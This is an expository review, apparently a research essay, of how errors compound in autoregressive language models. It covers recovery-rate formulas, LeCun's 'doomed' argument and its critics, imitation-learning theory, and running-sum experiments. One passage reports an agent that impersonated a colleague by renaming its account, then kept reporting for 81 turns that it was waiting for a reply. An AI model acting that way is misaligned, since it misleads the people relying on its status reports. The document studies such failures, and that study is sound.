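The simpler of the paper's two theoretical propositions concerns separate parts. Long multiplication of an m-digit number by an n-digit number computes n smaller products, one for each digit of the second number, then shifts and adds them. If the model errs independently on each product with probability ε and adds perfectly, all the products are right with probability (1 − ε)^n. The answer can also be right because errors cancel. For 12 × 34, the correct products are 48 and 36, which give 48 + 360 = 408, but the incorrect products 58 and 35 also give 58 + 350 = 408. Such coincidences are rare in long multiplication, so under these assumptions (1 − ε)^n is very close to the probability of a correct answer.

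The other proposition concerns chains, in which each step works on the result of the one before, and it allows for recovery. Let s(n) be the probability that the process is in a right state after n steps. There are two ways to be right after step n. The process was right before and the step went well, which has probability (1 − ε)s(n−1), or it was wrong before and the step put it right. If c is the recovery rate, the second has probability c(1 − s(n−1)). Adding the two gives

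s(n) = (1 − ε − c) s(n−1) + c

The probability stops changing when as many runs recover at each step as go wrong, and this happens at c/(c + ε). For a process that starts in a right state, the full solution is

s(n) = c/(c + ε) + [ε/(c + ε)] × (1 − ε − c)^n

Without recovery (c = 0), accuracy after n steps is (1 − ε)^n. With any recovery, accuracy levels off above zero. If 2% of steps go wrong and a wrong process recovers at 5% of steps, accuracy levels off at 71%.

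| Steps | No recovery | c = 0.002 | c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.7% | 81.9% | 85.3% |
| 50 | 36.4% | 39.0% | 72.2% |
| 100 | 13.3% | 18.9% | 71.4% |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 9.1% | 71.4% |

*(ε = 0.02 throughout.)*

In the last column, 71.4% of runs are correct at step 100, but only 13.3% have had no errors, so about 81% of the correct runs contain an earlier error. This figure is close to Dziri and colleagues' 82.3% only by coincidence, because of the numbers chosen here. Recovery barely matters in short runs, where few errors have happened yet, so a test of ten steps would hardly distinguish the three columns.

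The level depends only on the ratio of the recovery rate c to the error rate ε, so halving ε raises it as much as doubling c. For the process to level off at 90%, c must be nine times ε, for example 0.18 when ε is 0.02.

Dziri and colleagues define c as an upper bound on the recovery rate, so in their proof c/(c + ε) is a ceiling on long-run accuracy. Accuracy reaches that ceiling only if c is the true recovery rate and the recovery and error rates both stay constant. The correct formula is in the paper's appendix, since the informal version in the main text omits the separate term c/(c + ε). With the numbers above, the informal version would imply that a single step goes wrong at least 73% of the time, although its error rate is 2%.

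### How large is the recovery rate?

The proposition supports a pessimistic conclusion only if c is much smaller than ε. Dziri and colleagues argue that it is, because a step that receives a wrong input can produce the right output only by chance. If the step has 1,000 possible outputs and its errors fall evenly among them, c is about a thousandth of ε, and the ceiling on accuracy is about 0.1%.

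This is a good argument about a machine that sees only the last result. But a transformer can also read the original problem and all its earlier working, so it may be able to redo a calculation instead of reaching the right value by chance. Dziri and colleagues' own data also suggest that transformers can recover. They found high rates of restoration errors, which are recoveries in the formula's sense, in both the puzzles and the dynamic programming task. They interpret these as signs of memorisation, which may be right, but the formula depends only on the rate of recovery, whatever its cause.

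In arithmetic, c is kept low because the answer includes the digits written at each step, so an early error can ruin the result even if the calculation later returns to the right track. Suppose someone multiplies 347 by 6 and carries 5 instead of 4 from the units. The tens column then gives 29 instead of 28. Both leave a carry of 2, so the carry is correct again after one step, but the wrong tens digit remains and the answer is 2,092 instead of 2,082.

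Newer models that reason at length before answering recover from errors far more often than chance would allow. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) had models that currently held a wrong answer reason for another 256 tokens. When the model had given the same wrong answer at every recent check, a Qwen3 model reached the right one in 10.3% of continuations and a DeepSeek model in 5.4%. When most of the recent answers had differed from the current one, the rates were 31.3% and 27.9%. For the recovery rate c to be a tenth of the error rate ε, even at the lowest of these recovery rates, the model would have to lose a right answer in more than half of such continuations. At the highest, ε would have to exceed 100%, which is impossible.

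The same figures suggest that c is not constant. The longer a run stays wrong, the less likely it is to recover, perhaps because those problems are harder. A formula with one average rate will therefore overestimate the chance of recovery for runs that have been wrong for a while.

Recovery also depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured how often models still reached the right answer after at least one detected failure in their reasoning. On benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation, models trained to think before answering recovered two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-following models. On LogiQA2, which the paper classes as pattern matching, the instruction-following models recovered more often. With no detected failure, both kinds of model were right 96–99% of the time.

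Results are more mixed for language-model agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already met one error recovered from 56.8% of later ones without help. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, but recovering from only some errors (18.0% completed) was no better than recovering from none (20.6%). The tasks with full recovery may have been easier, so recovery alone may not explain their higher completion rate.

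*SecondChance* (2026) reports more pessimistic results. The best model it tested, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of cases on its own and in 27% with a repair plan. Across all models, 5% of runs with a plan (72 of 1,437) ended in complete recovery. These figures are low partly because some errors in the benchmark have no known fix. The benchmark also measures correcting an error separately from recovering completely. In one environment, Llama-3.3-70B with a plan corrected 26% of the errors but never fully recovered.

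### A third state

The two-state formula can't represent errors that can't be undone, such as sending a message to the wrong person, which an agent may notice but can't reverse. The formula gives every wrong run the same chance of recovering at every later step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. An error turns a clean run into a contaminated one, which may then return to clean or fail.

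In one example of contamination, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. At any of those turns, it could have checked who had received the message.

Wang and colleagues use illustrative rates. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. Without recovery, about 11% of runs have not failed after 100 steps, and fewer than half of those are clean. If contaminated runs also have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 64% of runs have not failed after 100 steps, and nearly all of those are clean.

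Without the third state, failure, accuracy would level off at 89% with these error and recovery rates. With it, the share of runs that have not failed keeps shrinking, reaching 1% by step 1,000. A contaminated run fails at 5% of steps and recovers at 25%, so it has a one-in-six chance of failing before it recovers. The 3% rate of new errors therefore acts roughly like a 0.5% rate of fatal errors (the exact long-run figure is 0.46%). This is the multiplication model with a smaller error rate, so recovery makes runs last longer but not indefinitely.

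Wang and colleagues conclude that survival in their model depends mainly on the recovery rate, but the rate of new errors matters just as much here. Doubling recovery to 50% would reduce the long-run failure rate to 0.26% per step, and halving the rate of new errors would reduce it to 0.24%. (These numbers all assume that contamination doesn't itself make further errors more likely, which it often does.)

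The main part of their paper is a study of 95 failed runs by real agents, annotated by a language model. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only 7 and never removed the error completely. These counts can't be used to estimate c, because the sample excluded runs that recovered and succeeded. They do suggest that when agents fail to recover, the cause is often not a lack of information.

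### Small errors that add up to a threshold

Raju and Netrapalli doubt that the errors in long calculations are separate events. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (2026), they start from attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token counts when a transformer produces the next one. Adding two long numbers requires attention to only two digits and a carry at each step. If the model also gives a little weight to the irrelevant digits, the small errors add up over a long problem. The model still picks the right token as long as that token is the closest to its output, but once the accumulated error crosses a threshold, it picks a wrong one.

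Their formula has two adjustable parameters. One is a noise rate, r, and the other, q, is roughly the number of plausible wrong directions in which the error can push the output. For a task of length L, the accuracy is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rL²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function, and γ is the same integral taken from 0 to its second argument. The ratio is the probability that the sum of the squares of q random errors stays below the threshold. With q = 2 it simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rL²)), which is easy to compare with p^n. The table uses r = 0.0001 and the value of p that makes the two formulas agree at length 100.

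| Length | Threshold formula | p^n |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 100% | 89.2% |
| 50 | 98.2% | 79.5% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 200 | 22.1% | 40.0% |
| 400 | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

Accuracy stays near 100% for longer and then drops faster. Between lengths 50 and 100, the average error rate per step rises twelvefold, which is the kind of climb that short tests miss. Very long problems fare better than under p^n, because accuracy there falls only as a power of L. (The main text gives that power as −2q, but the formula in the appendix gives −q, which is also what the case q = 2 shows.)

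Raju and Netrapalli report that the multiplication model does not fit their data well. They attribute this to dependence between errors: a model uses the same slightly wrong attention settings throughout a calculation, so a mistake in representing an early token contributes to every later step.

They tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks. These included reversing lists, adding decimal and binary numbers, multiplying 7,869 by numbers of increasing length, and the dynamic programming problem from *Faith and Fate*. The prompt spelled out the algorithm for that problem, and for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, it gave a rule for finding each move. Accuracy still collapsed as the tasks got longer, so the models were failing to carry out a method they had been given. Accuracy on the Tower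 of Hanoi also did not level off as the two-state formula would predict with strong recovery.

The formula fitted nearly all of the 24 combinations of task and model, but it somewhat overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists and did not fit Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition at all. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow a fixed procedure, its accuracy did fit the curve, but the fitted q was 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions.

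The L² in the formula assumes that the small errors reinforce one another. If they were unrelated, the term would be L, and that version fitted equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli preferred L² because it gave values of q that are easier to interpret. So the curves support some kind of gradual accumulation followed by a threshold, but they don't establish that the small errors are correlated.

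Their experiment with a different prompt is better evidence for the mechanism. They asked Flash to turn each number into a polynomial before multiplying, so that the digit in the hundreds place is labeled x². Flash was more accurate with this prompt than either Flash or Pro had been with the ordinary one, and the fitted noise rate fell from 0.022 to 0.0038. If every written step were equally likely to go wrong, accuracy should have dropped, because the polynomials make the working longer. The labels seem to have made it easier for the model to attend to the right digits, as the theory predicts.

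### Multiplication since GPT-4

Dziri and colleagues' experiments did not settle whether transformers can't learn to multiply or the usual training doesn't teach them to. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes research in which, after standard fine-tuning, models with two to twelve layers correctly computed less than 1% of four-digit by four-digit products. The models had not learned to store intermediate results and retrieve them later. Dataconomy's *Standard AI models fail simple math without specialized training* (2025) reports that a model in the same research reached 100% accuracy when its training began with written steps and gradually removed them, so the obstacle was the training method, at least for products of this size.

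Large general-purpose models have become much better at arithmetic, mainly when they can write out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, frontier models still could not multiply five-digit numbers in mid-2026, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight digits, that smaller models collapsed at four, and that all of them failed at fifteen. Long additions remained manageable because the number of carries grows linearly with the number of digits, whereas the number of one-digit products in a multiplication grows quadratically. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that the total number of digits multiplied by the number of non-zero digits strongly predicts accuracy. A long number full of zeros is therefore easier to multiply than its length suggests, as expected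 if the amount of work matters.

A rough estimate of the progress since GPT-4 treats each one-digit product, with its share of carrying and adding, as one step. A three-digit multiplication then has nine steps, so GPT-4's 59% accuracy implies an error rate of 5.7% per step. An eight-digit multiplication has 64 steps, so accuracy above 50% implies an error rate below 1.1%. If accuracy at eight digits were exactly 50%, p^n would give 9% at fifteen digits, while a threshold would give a steeper fall. The reported result, "all fail", is too coarse to show which description is right.

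*LLM Mental Math*, an informal check updated in June 2026, gave each model seven multiplication problems, five times each. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 right, including 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In an earlier round, *Are LLMs any good at mental math*, OpenAI's reasoning models had failed only on that problem. But the problem is well known and its answer may well be in the training data, so a random pair of nine-digit numbers would have been a better test.

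## LeCun's argument that autoregressive models must diverge

The best-known application of the multiplication model to language models treats every token as a step, so it covers even text that, unlike long multiplication, has no steps a program can mark one by one. It comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Since 2023 he has argued that models which write one token at a time must diverge from correct answers as their output gets longer.

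Autoregressive models predict each token from the ones before it. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes LeCun's explanation of the procedure. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model that assigns a high probability to "ana" after "John ate a ban", and then to a space after "banana". The function is the same at every step, and only the text carries over, so if the system picks a bad token, the model has to continue from it.

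### The argument and how LeCun has revised it

In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) drew a tree of all possible token sequences with a smaller tree of "correct" answers inside it. If any one token has probability e of taking the model out of the smaller tree, he argued, then an answer of length n is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He concluded that autoregressive language models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

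He had already posted the argument on Twitter in March 2023, after a debate at New York University about whether language models need sensory grounding. A Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always err"), preserves the posts. In them, LeCun grants that training can reduce e but says it cannot eliminate the problem. He says the same of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide further training.

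The assumption that errors are independent does not appear on the Harvard slide. But LeCun said the formula depends on it in an interview the same month, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, and called it "a very strong assumption". By September 2025 the assumption was on the slide. PPC Land, a trade publication, quotes the formula from his seminar at New York University with "assuming independence of errors" in brackets.

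LeCun also told Fridman that the probability of a nonsensical answer increases exponentially with length, which isn't quite what the formula implies. Under the formula, the probability of a correct answer falls exponentially, so the probability of an incorrect one rises almost linearly at first and then flattens.

Training cannot eliminate the problem if e is a constant above zero, because the probability of a correct answer still approaches zero as answers grow without bound. But if e were one in a million, answers of 10,000 tokens would be correct 99% of the time, and someone who never needed longer answers would rarely see an error. To conclude that autoregressive models are "doomed", LeCun must also assume that training can't lower e as fast as people lengthen the tasks they set.

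Fridman asked whether the training data might pull a model back towards the truth. LeCun answered that developers can fine-tune a model on the questions people commonly ask, perhaps 80% of them, but that the remaining questions are too numerous for anyone to cover. As evidence, he said that adding a random string of characters to a prompt, or swapping a few words into another language, makes a model that had answered well produce nonsense. These examples show that e is much higher for some prompts than for others, but not that errors build up over the length of an answer.

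His later statements rely on this second argument and on the absence of planning. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun lists three limitations of language models: they try to predict details that are unpredictable, they can't plan with a model of the world, and fine-tuning can't cover the long tail of questions. None of the three concerns the length of the answer. He adds that some systems reason by generating many candidate sequences and having a separate network choose among them, but says these are no longer pure language models. *AI for the Real World* (Gamble) quotes him calling chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, "a very, very inefficient way of coercing autoregressive prediction systems" towards reasoning. He still sees the approach as essentially a dead end, according to Brown University's (2026) report of a talk he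 gave there.

Excluding search systems because they aren't purely autoregressive removes some counterexamples to the formula, but not chain-of-thought. A model that reasons at length in a single stream still picks one token at a time and feeds each back in. If such a model becomes more accurate by writing more, then either (1 − e)^n does not describe its accuracy or e does not mean what it seems to mean.

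### When a token leaves the tree

LeCun's picture of the tree doesn't define a token error, and most questions have an enormous number of correct answers. Suppose a piece of text is still in the tree as long as some continuation would make it a correct answer. Then neither an awkward synonym nor a false start is an error. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia and continues "no, that is the largest city, the capital is Canberra", a lenient marker will accept the answer, so the text was still in the tree after the word "Sydney".

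This strict definition makes any token that leaves the tree a fatal error and rules out recovery. It also makes the formula easier to defend. As the chain rule showed, (1 − e)^n requires only a constant hazard, so LeCun doesn't need the independence assumption that his critics attack.

But under the strict definition, e depends on the marker, so the same model writing the same text can have an e close to zero or a substantial one. If the marker looks only at the final answer, the model can correct anything it has written, and hardly any token is fatal until the model commits to an answer and stops. Longer working then doesn't in itself make a correct answer less likely. If the marker instead fails an answer for containing any false statement, "Sydney" is fatal at once.

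We could also count every visible mistake as an error. This e is clearly above zero, and we can measure it by reading the model's output, but many of the mistakes it counts will be recoverable or inconsequential. LeCun's argument is persuasive only if it combines the two definitions, using a substantial e from the loose one while assuming, as the strict one does, that the model can't recover from an error.

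The error rate e also depends on how the system picks tokens, so it isn't a fixed property of a trained network. Suppose a model puts 1% of its probability on bad tokens at every step, but its most probable token is always a good one. A system that samples from these probabilities will err at 1% of steps on average, while one that always takes the most probable token will never err. Real models sometimes give a bad token the highest probability, so always taking the most probable token won't eliminate every error.

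### "Inner monologue works"

The bluntest reply to LeCun came in the comments on the LessWrong post. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who called LeCun "trivially wrong" and gave as proof that "inner monologue works", using a common name for chain-of-thought at the time. A model can write down a wrong answer while reasoning, then notice the mistake and correct it. The probability of error rises and then falls, which couldn't happen if errors only accumulated. Gwern argued that these models might diverge for some other reason, but not for the one LeCun gave.

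This refutes the argument if e counts visible mistakes. Under the strict definition, the probability that the text is still in the tree can't rise, but a model that corrects itself never left the tree. Gwern anticipated this kind of defence. He allowed that some quantity, such as the total log-likelihood loss, might only increase with every token, but said it would then be irrelevant to whether the final answer is right.

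Gwern's proof shows only that the recovery rate is above zero. If that rate is low, accuracy would still fall a long way before levelling off, and LeCun's formula would be a good approximation for all but the longest answers. The reasoning models in the previous section, which corrected wrong answers in 5% to 31% of continuations, are much better evidence for Gwern's view than the little that was available when he wrote in 2023.

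### Text that drifts away from its training data

A commenter called Razied thought that Gwern had answered only the weaker half of the argument. In Razied's version, a model predicts well because the preceding text resembles the human writing it was trained on. Each token the model writes makes that text slightly less typical. Razied's example was a model annotating a chess game that writes "the queen was captured" when it was not. Chess books don't contain this mistake, so the model's training gave it no examples of what should follow. It treats the false statement as true, and its next moves make even less sense.

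According to Razied, fixing this would require a collection of language models' mistakes, each followed by its correction, many times larger than the internet. The post's author doubted that it would need to be that large, because a model that learns to correct small deviations never reaches the large ones. People also write about their own thinking, so imitating their text might teach a model some of their methods, whereas watching only a chess master's moves teaches very little about how the master chooses them.

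Pressed to restate the argument without (1 − e)^n, Razied turned to information theory. Let p be the process that generates human text and q the model. A typical human text of length n has a probability under p of about exp(−nH(p)), where H is the entropy per token, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. A text written by the model has a typical probability under p of about

exp(−n[D(q‖p) + H(q)])

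where D(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from p at each token. If the quantity in square brackets exceeds H(p) by some amount τ, the model's text becomes less probable than human text by a factor of e^(−nτ). (Here e is the base of natural logarithms.) Razied argued that τ is always positive, so that a long enough text by any imperfect model ends up far outside anything the model has seen.

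The claim about τ is false. Suppose people write "while" 90% of the time and "whilst" 10% of the time, and a model always writes "while". H(p) is 0.325, and H(q) is zero because the model is completely predictable. The divergence is 0.105, so τ is −0.22. After a hundred such choices, the model's text is more probable under human habits than a typical human text is, at about 1 in 38,000 compared with about 1 in 130 trillion.

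Anyone who counted the words could still tell that no ordinary person wrote it. So Razied was right that the two kinds of text grow apart with length, but every word can still be acceptable. The post makes this objection more generally. Joint probabilities of n variables nearly always shrink or separate exponentially with n, and we want each step of a model's output to make sense given the text so far, not the whole sequence to be something a person could have written.

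Drift could still cause mistakes, since an odd text may be harder to continue sensibly, but how much harder is an empirical question. Razied repeated the chess experiment with GPT-4, which played legal and reasonable moves for 24 turns and then proposed three illegal ones. This was much better than GPT-3.5 had done, and Razied eventually said that "doomed" was too strong. A defender of the argument in the same discussion suggested that how long a model stays coherent might depend on the skill. The internet contains many small grammatical slips followed by good grammar, so a model may be able to keep recovering from those indefinitely. Published scientific papers seldom show an author making a mistake and fixing it, so a model may not learn to recover from mistakes in that kind of writing.

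### What the theory of imitation learning proves

Razied's worry has a long history in robotics, where engineers train a machine to copy an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved the classic result in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose the learner chooses a wrong action with probability ε, averaged over the situations the expert gets into, and each step can add a loss of at most 1. Over T steps, the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The learner has T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability of about ε. After a mistake, it may be in a situation the expert never showed it and incur the full loss at each of up to T remaining steps.

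Ross and Bagnell showed that this worst case can happen. The multiplication model without recovery comes close to it. If ε is 0.001, a run of 100 steps is in a wrong state for 4.9 steps on average, and a run of 200 steps for 18.8, nearly four times as many. A learner that returned to the right state after a single bad step would average 0.1 wrong steps in the shorter run and 0.2 in the longer one.

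Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the learner trains on those answers. If a single mistake adds at most u to the total loss, the excess loss falls to roughly uTε, which grows only linearly with T. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts is a different method, but it also trains the model on situations that its own actions produced. A model can produce by itself the collection of mistakes that Razied thought nobody could assemble, at least where a program can check the results.

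Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that even plain copying can avoid the quadratic growth. They analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which is also the standard loss for language models. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the gap in total reward between expert and learner is at most on the order of

R × log|Π| / N

Here N is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of rules the learner chooses among, and R is the largest total reward a run can earn. The formula doesn't include the length of the task, but R can depend on it. If a run earns 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise, R is 1 however long the run is. If each of T steps can earn up to 1, R is T, so the gap grows linearly with T.

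The logarithmic loss of a sequence is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so training on it fits the probability of the whole sequence. Suppose a model trained on sequences of length n has a 5% chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a sequence. Its average error rate per token is then about 0.05/n. If another model is trained on the same number of sequences, each ten times as long, and also has a 5% chance of departing from the expert, its error rate per token is a tenth as high. The longer demonstrations give it more tokens to learn from. LeCun's formula keeps the per-token error rate e fixed as n grows, but here e falls in inverse proportion to n and the chance of a correct sequence stays the same.

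The theorem has demanding assumptions. The learner's set of rules must contain the expert's own rule and must not become more complicated as sequences get longer, as it would if every position needed its own rule. The theorem also covers only sequences like the demonstrations, so it doesn't apply to a model that writes texts ten times as long as any it was trained on. Human writers don't always continue a text the same way, and for experts who act partly at random, the bound generally has an additional term that shrinks only as 1/√N.

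The assumption that the expert's rule is available almost certainly fails for language models, since no network represents exactly how people write. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors do grow with length when the model is misspecified in this way. It compares the trained model with the best one the network could represent, and proves that any objective in the style of next-token prediction can do worse than that best model by a factor at least proportional to the sequence length. It also proves that a more robust version of the objective keeps the factor roughly proportional to the length.

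This is the best theoretical support for LeCun's general suspicion, though not for his formula. The factor is linear in length and multiplies an error that may be small to begin with. It also comes from the training method, because a learner with unlimited computing power could hold the factor to a constant. But Rohatgi and colleagues show that even for a simple class of autoregressive models, no efficient algorithm can avoid substantial growth, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute.

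Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that critics have confused two failures. In the first, a model predicts each next token well but still accumulates errors as it generates. In the second, training never teaches the model to predict the important tokens. Their example is a graph in which several paths lead away from a central node, and the model has to write out the path to a given goal. A person would start at the goal and trace the path back. During training, however, the model always sees the correct path up to the current node, so it can get nearly every token right by reading off the next connection, without learning how to choose a path. Only the first step away from the centre requires planning.

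When the trained model has to generate a path, it guesses the first step and then follows that path without error. With five paths, it is right about 20% of the time. Longer paths add tokens but no new chances to choose wrongly, so this failure doesn't compound. A checker that lets the model back up would help with accumulated errors, but Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that it wouldn't fix this gap in the model's learning. Writing the path in reverse solved the problem, because each node then has only one connection leading back to the centre.

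### Key tokens and the two-rate model

In the path task a single token determines whether the answer is right. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that ordinary text is similar in kind, and that a constant e averages over two very different populations. Key tokens depend on distant context or general knowledge, as factual claims and logical connectives do. The others follow from grammar and the words nearby. If k of the n tokens are key, their model is

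P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of the two kinds of token. They expect e_non to approach zero as context accumulates. The answer's reliability would then depend almost entirely on k, and they describe three ways in which k could grow more slowly than n. The table shows what these would mean for key tokens that go wrong 1% of the time, if the other tokens never fail and a text of 100 tokens has 10 key ones. It adds the case in which k simply keeps pace with n.

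| Length in tokens | k proportional to n | k grows as √n | k grows as log n | k stops at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| 1,000 | 36.6% | 72.8% | 86.0% | 81.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.004% | 36.6% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| 100,000 | about 0 | 4.2% | 77.8% | 81.8% |

Growth of k with the square root of n gives a stretched exponential, and logarithmic growth gives a power of n. If k stops growing, so does the risk, and a book would be as reliable as a chapter once the author had settled the main facts.

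The main measurement that Arbuzov and colleagues cite does not support any of the three. It compares how well a model predicts each token with a long context and with a short one, and shows that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on the long context. But if the share is 9% at every length, k is proportional to n. The paper describes k/n as "small and stable" in one place and says k grows more slowly than n in another, and these can't both be true. A stable share of 9% leads back to LeCun's formula, with an error rate roughly a tenth as large if only key tokens can fail.

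For reliability to level off above zero, e_non must fall toward zero fast enough that its sum over all the non-key tokens stays finite. If the error rate at position t falls as 1/t, the sum grows with the logarithm of the length n, and reliability declines as a power of n. If the error rate falls only as 1/√t, reliability declines as a stretched exponential, even when k is fixed.

Arbuzov and colleagues also point to a method that compresses 99% of a model's context with less than a 1.5% loss of accuracy, which they say requires k to be effectively bounded. That result suggests that a model needs to remember little of a text, but it doesn't show how many tokens could ruin an answer if they were wrong. For example, a digit in a sum may depend only on the digits beside it, but an error in that digit still makes the total wrong.

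They also cite self-consistency, a method that samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer. It raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. They say that a model of uniform, compounding errors can't explain this, because the samples would all fail. But such a model can explain the gain. If each step of a 50-step chain is right 98% of the time, 36% of chains are entirely right. The rest go wrong in different places and reach many different wrong answers, so the right one will usually be the most common.

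The paper's main weakness, which it acknowledges, is that k, e_key and e_non are "not yet jointly measured on a single benchmark" and its three regimes are argued from supporting evidence rather than fitted to data. The two-rate model is a reasonable account of why token counts are misleading, but whether the accuracy of long answers decays more slowly than exponentially is still open.

### Miranda's proposed test

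One way to find out is to measure success at many lengths and see which curve fits. Miranda's post *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (May 2026) proposed this but reported no measurements. It compares the geometric model, (1 − e)^n, with a two-state model in which a process that has gone wrong can recover, like the one derived from *Faith and Fate* in the previous section. The baseline is a constant chance of success at every length. Miranda has in mind systems that pair a language model with a strict checker, such as Lean's proof checker, so that the model can back up or try again after the checker rejects a step.

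Miranda says that if the two-state model fits better, LeCun's algebra is still correct but doesn't describe the systems people run. The useful comparison would then be between autoregressive models with and without a checker, which is a different research programme from abandoning autoregressive models.

An error rate that climbs with length makes the geometric curve steeper, so dropping one of the curve's assumptions doesn't always loosen it, contrary to what Miranda writes. Raju and Netrapalli's arithmetic results show roughly this pattern, as accuracy stays high and then drops quickly. Both of Miranda's curves fall fastest at the start, so neither can reproduce this, and the test would need to include a threshold model. It would also need a fixed unit of length, because his definition allows proof steps, words or pieces of code, and checking whole proof steps reveals little about the error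 rate per token.

If a checker only stops most bad steps from entering the text, the probability of success still falls geometrically, but more slowly. It can level off above zero if the checker lets the model undo bad steps that it accepted earlier.

But a curve that levels off doesn't prove recovery. The model in the earlier example never errs on half of its questions and errs on 2% of steps on the other half. If it never recovers, its success rate after n steps is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98^n. Now suppose instead that all the problems are equally hard, and that at each step the model has a 1% chance of erring if it is on track and a 1% chance of recovering if it is not. The two-state formula gives the same expression, so both success rates level off at 50%. Whenever ε and c add up to less than 1, some mixture of problems on which the model never errs and problems that are all equally hard and on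 which it never recovers produces the same curve. LeCun's long tail of unusual prompts would create roughly this kind of mixture.

An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by running the model many times on each problem at the same length. If the model recovers, it will solve each problem in about half of its long runs. If the problems differ in difficulty, it will solve some every time and the others almost never.

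## Running sums and agents whose errors breed more errors

Miranda's test needs a task that an experimenter can lengthen without making the steps harder. Sinha and colleagues had already built a similar task in 2025. They suspected that people often mistake failures of execution for failures of reasoning. An agent booking a flight must decide what to compare and know how to read a baggage allowance. It must then look up each flight and update its shortlist, and it can make a mistake at any of these steps even if the plan is perfect.

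Their task tests only execution. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At each turn, the experimenter supplies a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The model doesn't have to plan which words to look up or use any knowledge beyond what is in the dictionary.

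Of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main experiment, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. That step is unusually easy, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to copy a number. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. That result implies an average accuracy below 95.5% per step, since a model with a constant accuracy of 99% would take 69 turns to fail in half of its runs, not 15. Larger models lasted many more turns, although the task requires no extra knowledge.

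### Planting errors in the history

Sinha and colleagues score a turn as right if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so a mistake at turn 5 doesn't automatically make turn 6 wrong. Accuracy still fell as the runs went on. The growing length of the text or the model's own earlier mistakes could have caused this.

To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The histories were equally long, so differences in accuracy show the effect of the errors. This makes the experiment causal evidence, unlike a comparison between runs that happened to go well and runs that didn't.

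Both explanations were right. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. Sinha and colleagues attribute this drop to the length of the text, though the totals also tend to grow and become harder to add to. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors in the history, an effect they call self-conditioning.

A language model learns to continue the patterns in a text. This is useful when a prompt contains a few solved examples, but a history full of wrong sums also serves as a set of examples, so the model may produce more wrong sums. Razied feared the same for a model annotating a chess game.

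Making the models larger removed only the effect of length. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a history without errors, but errors planted in the history still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern is in their context, including a pattern of mistakes.

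### A clean run never meets its own errors

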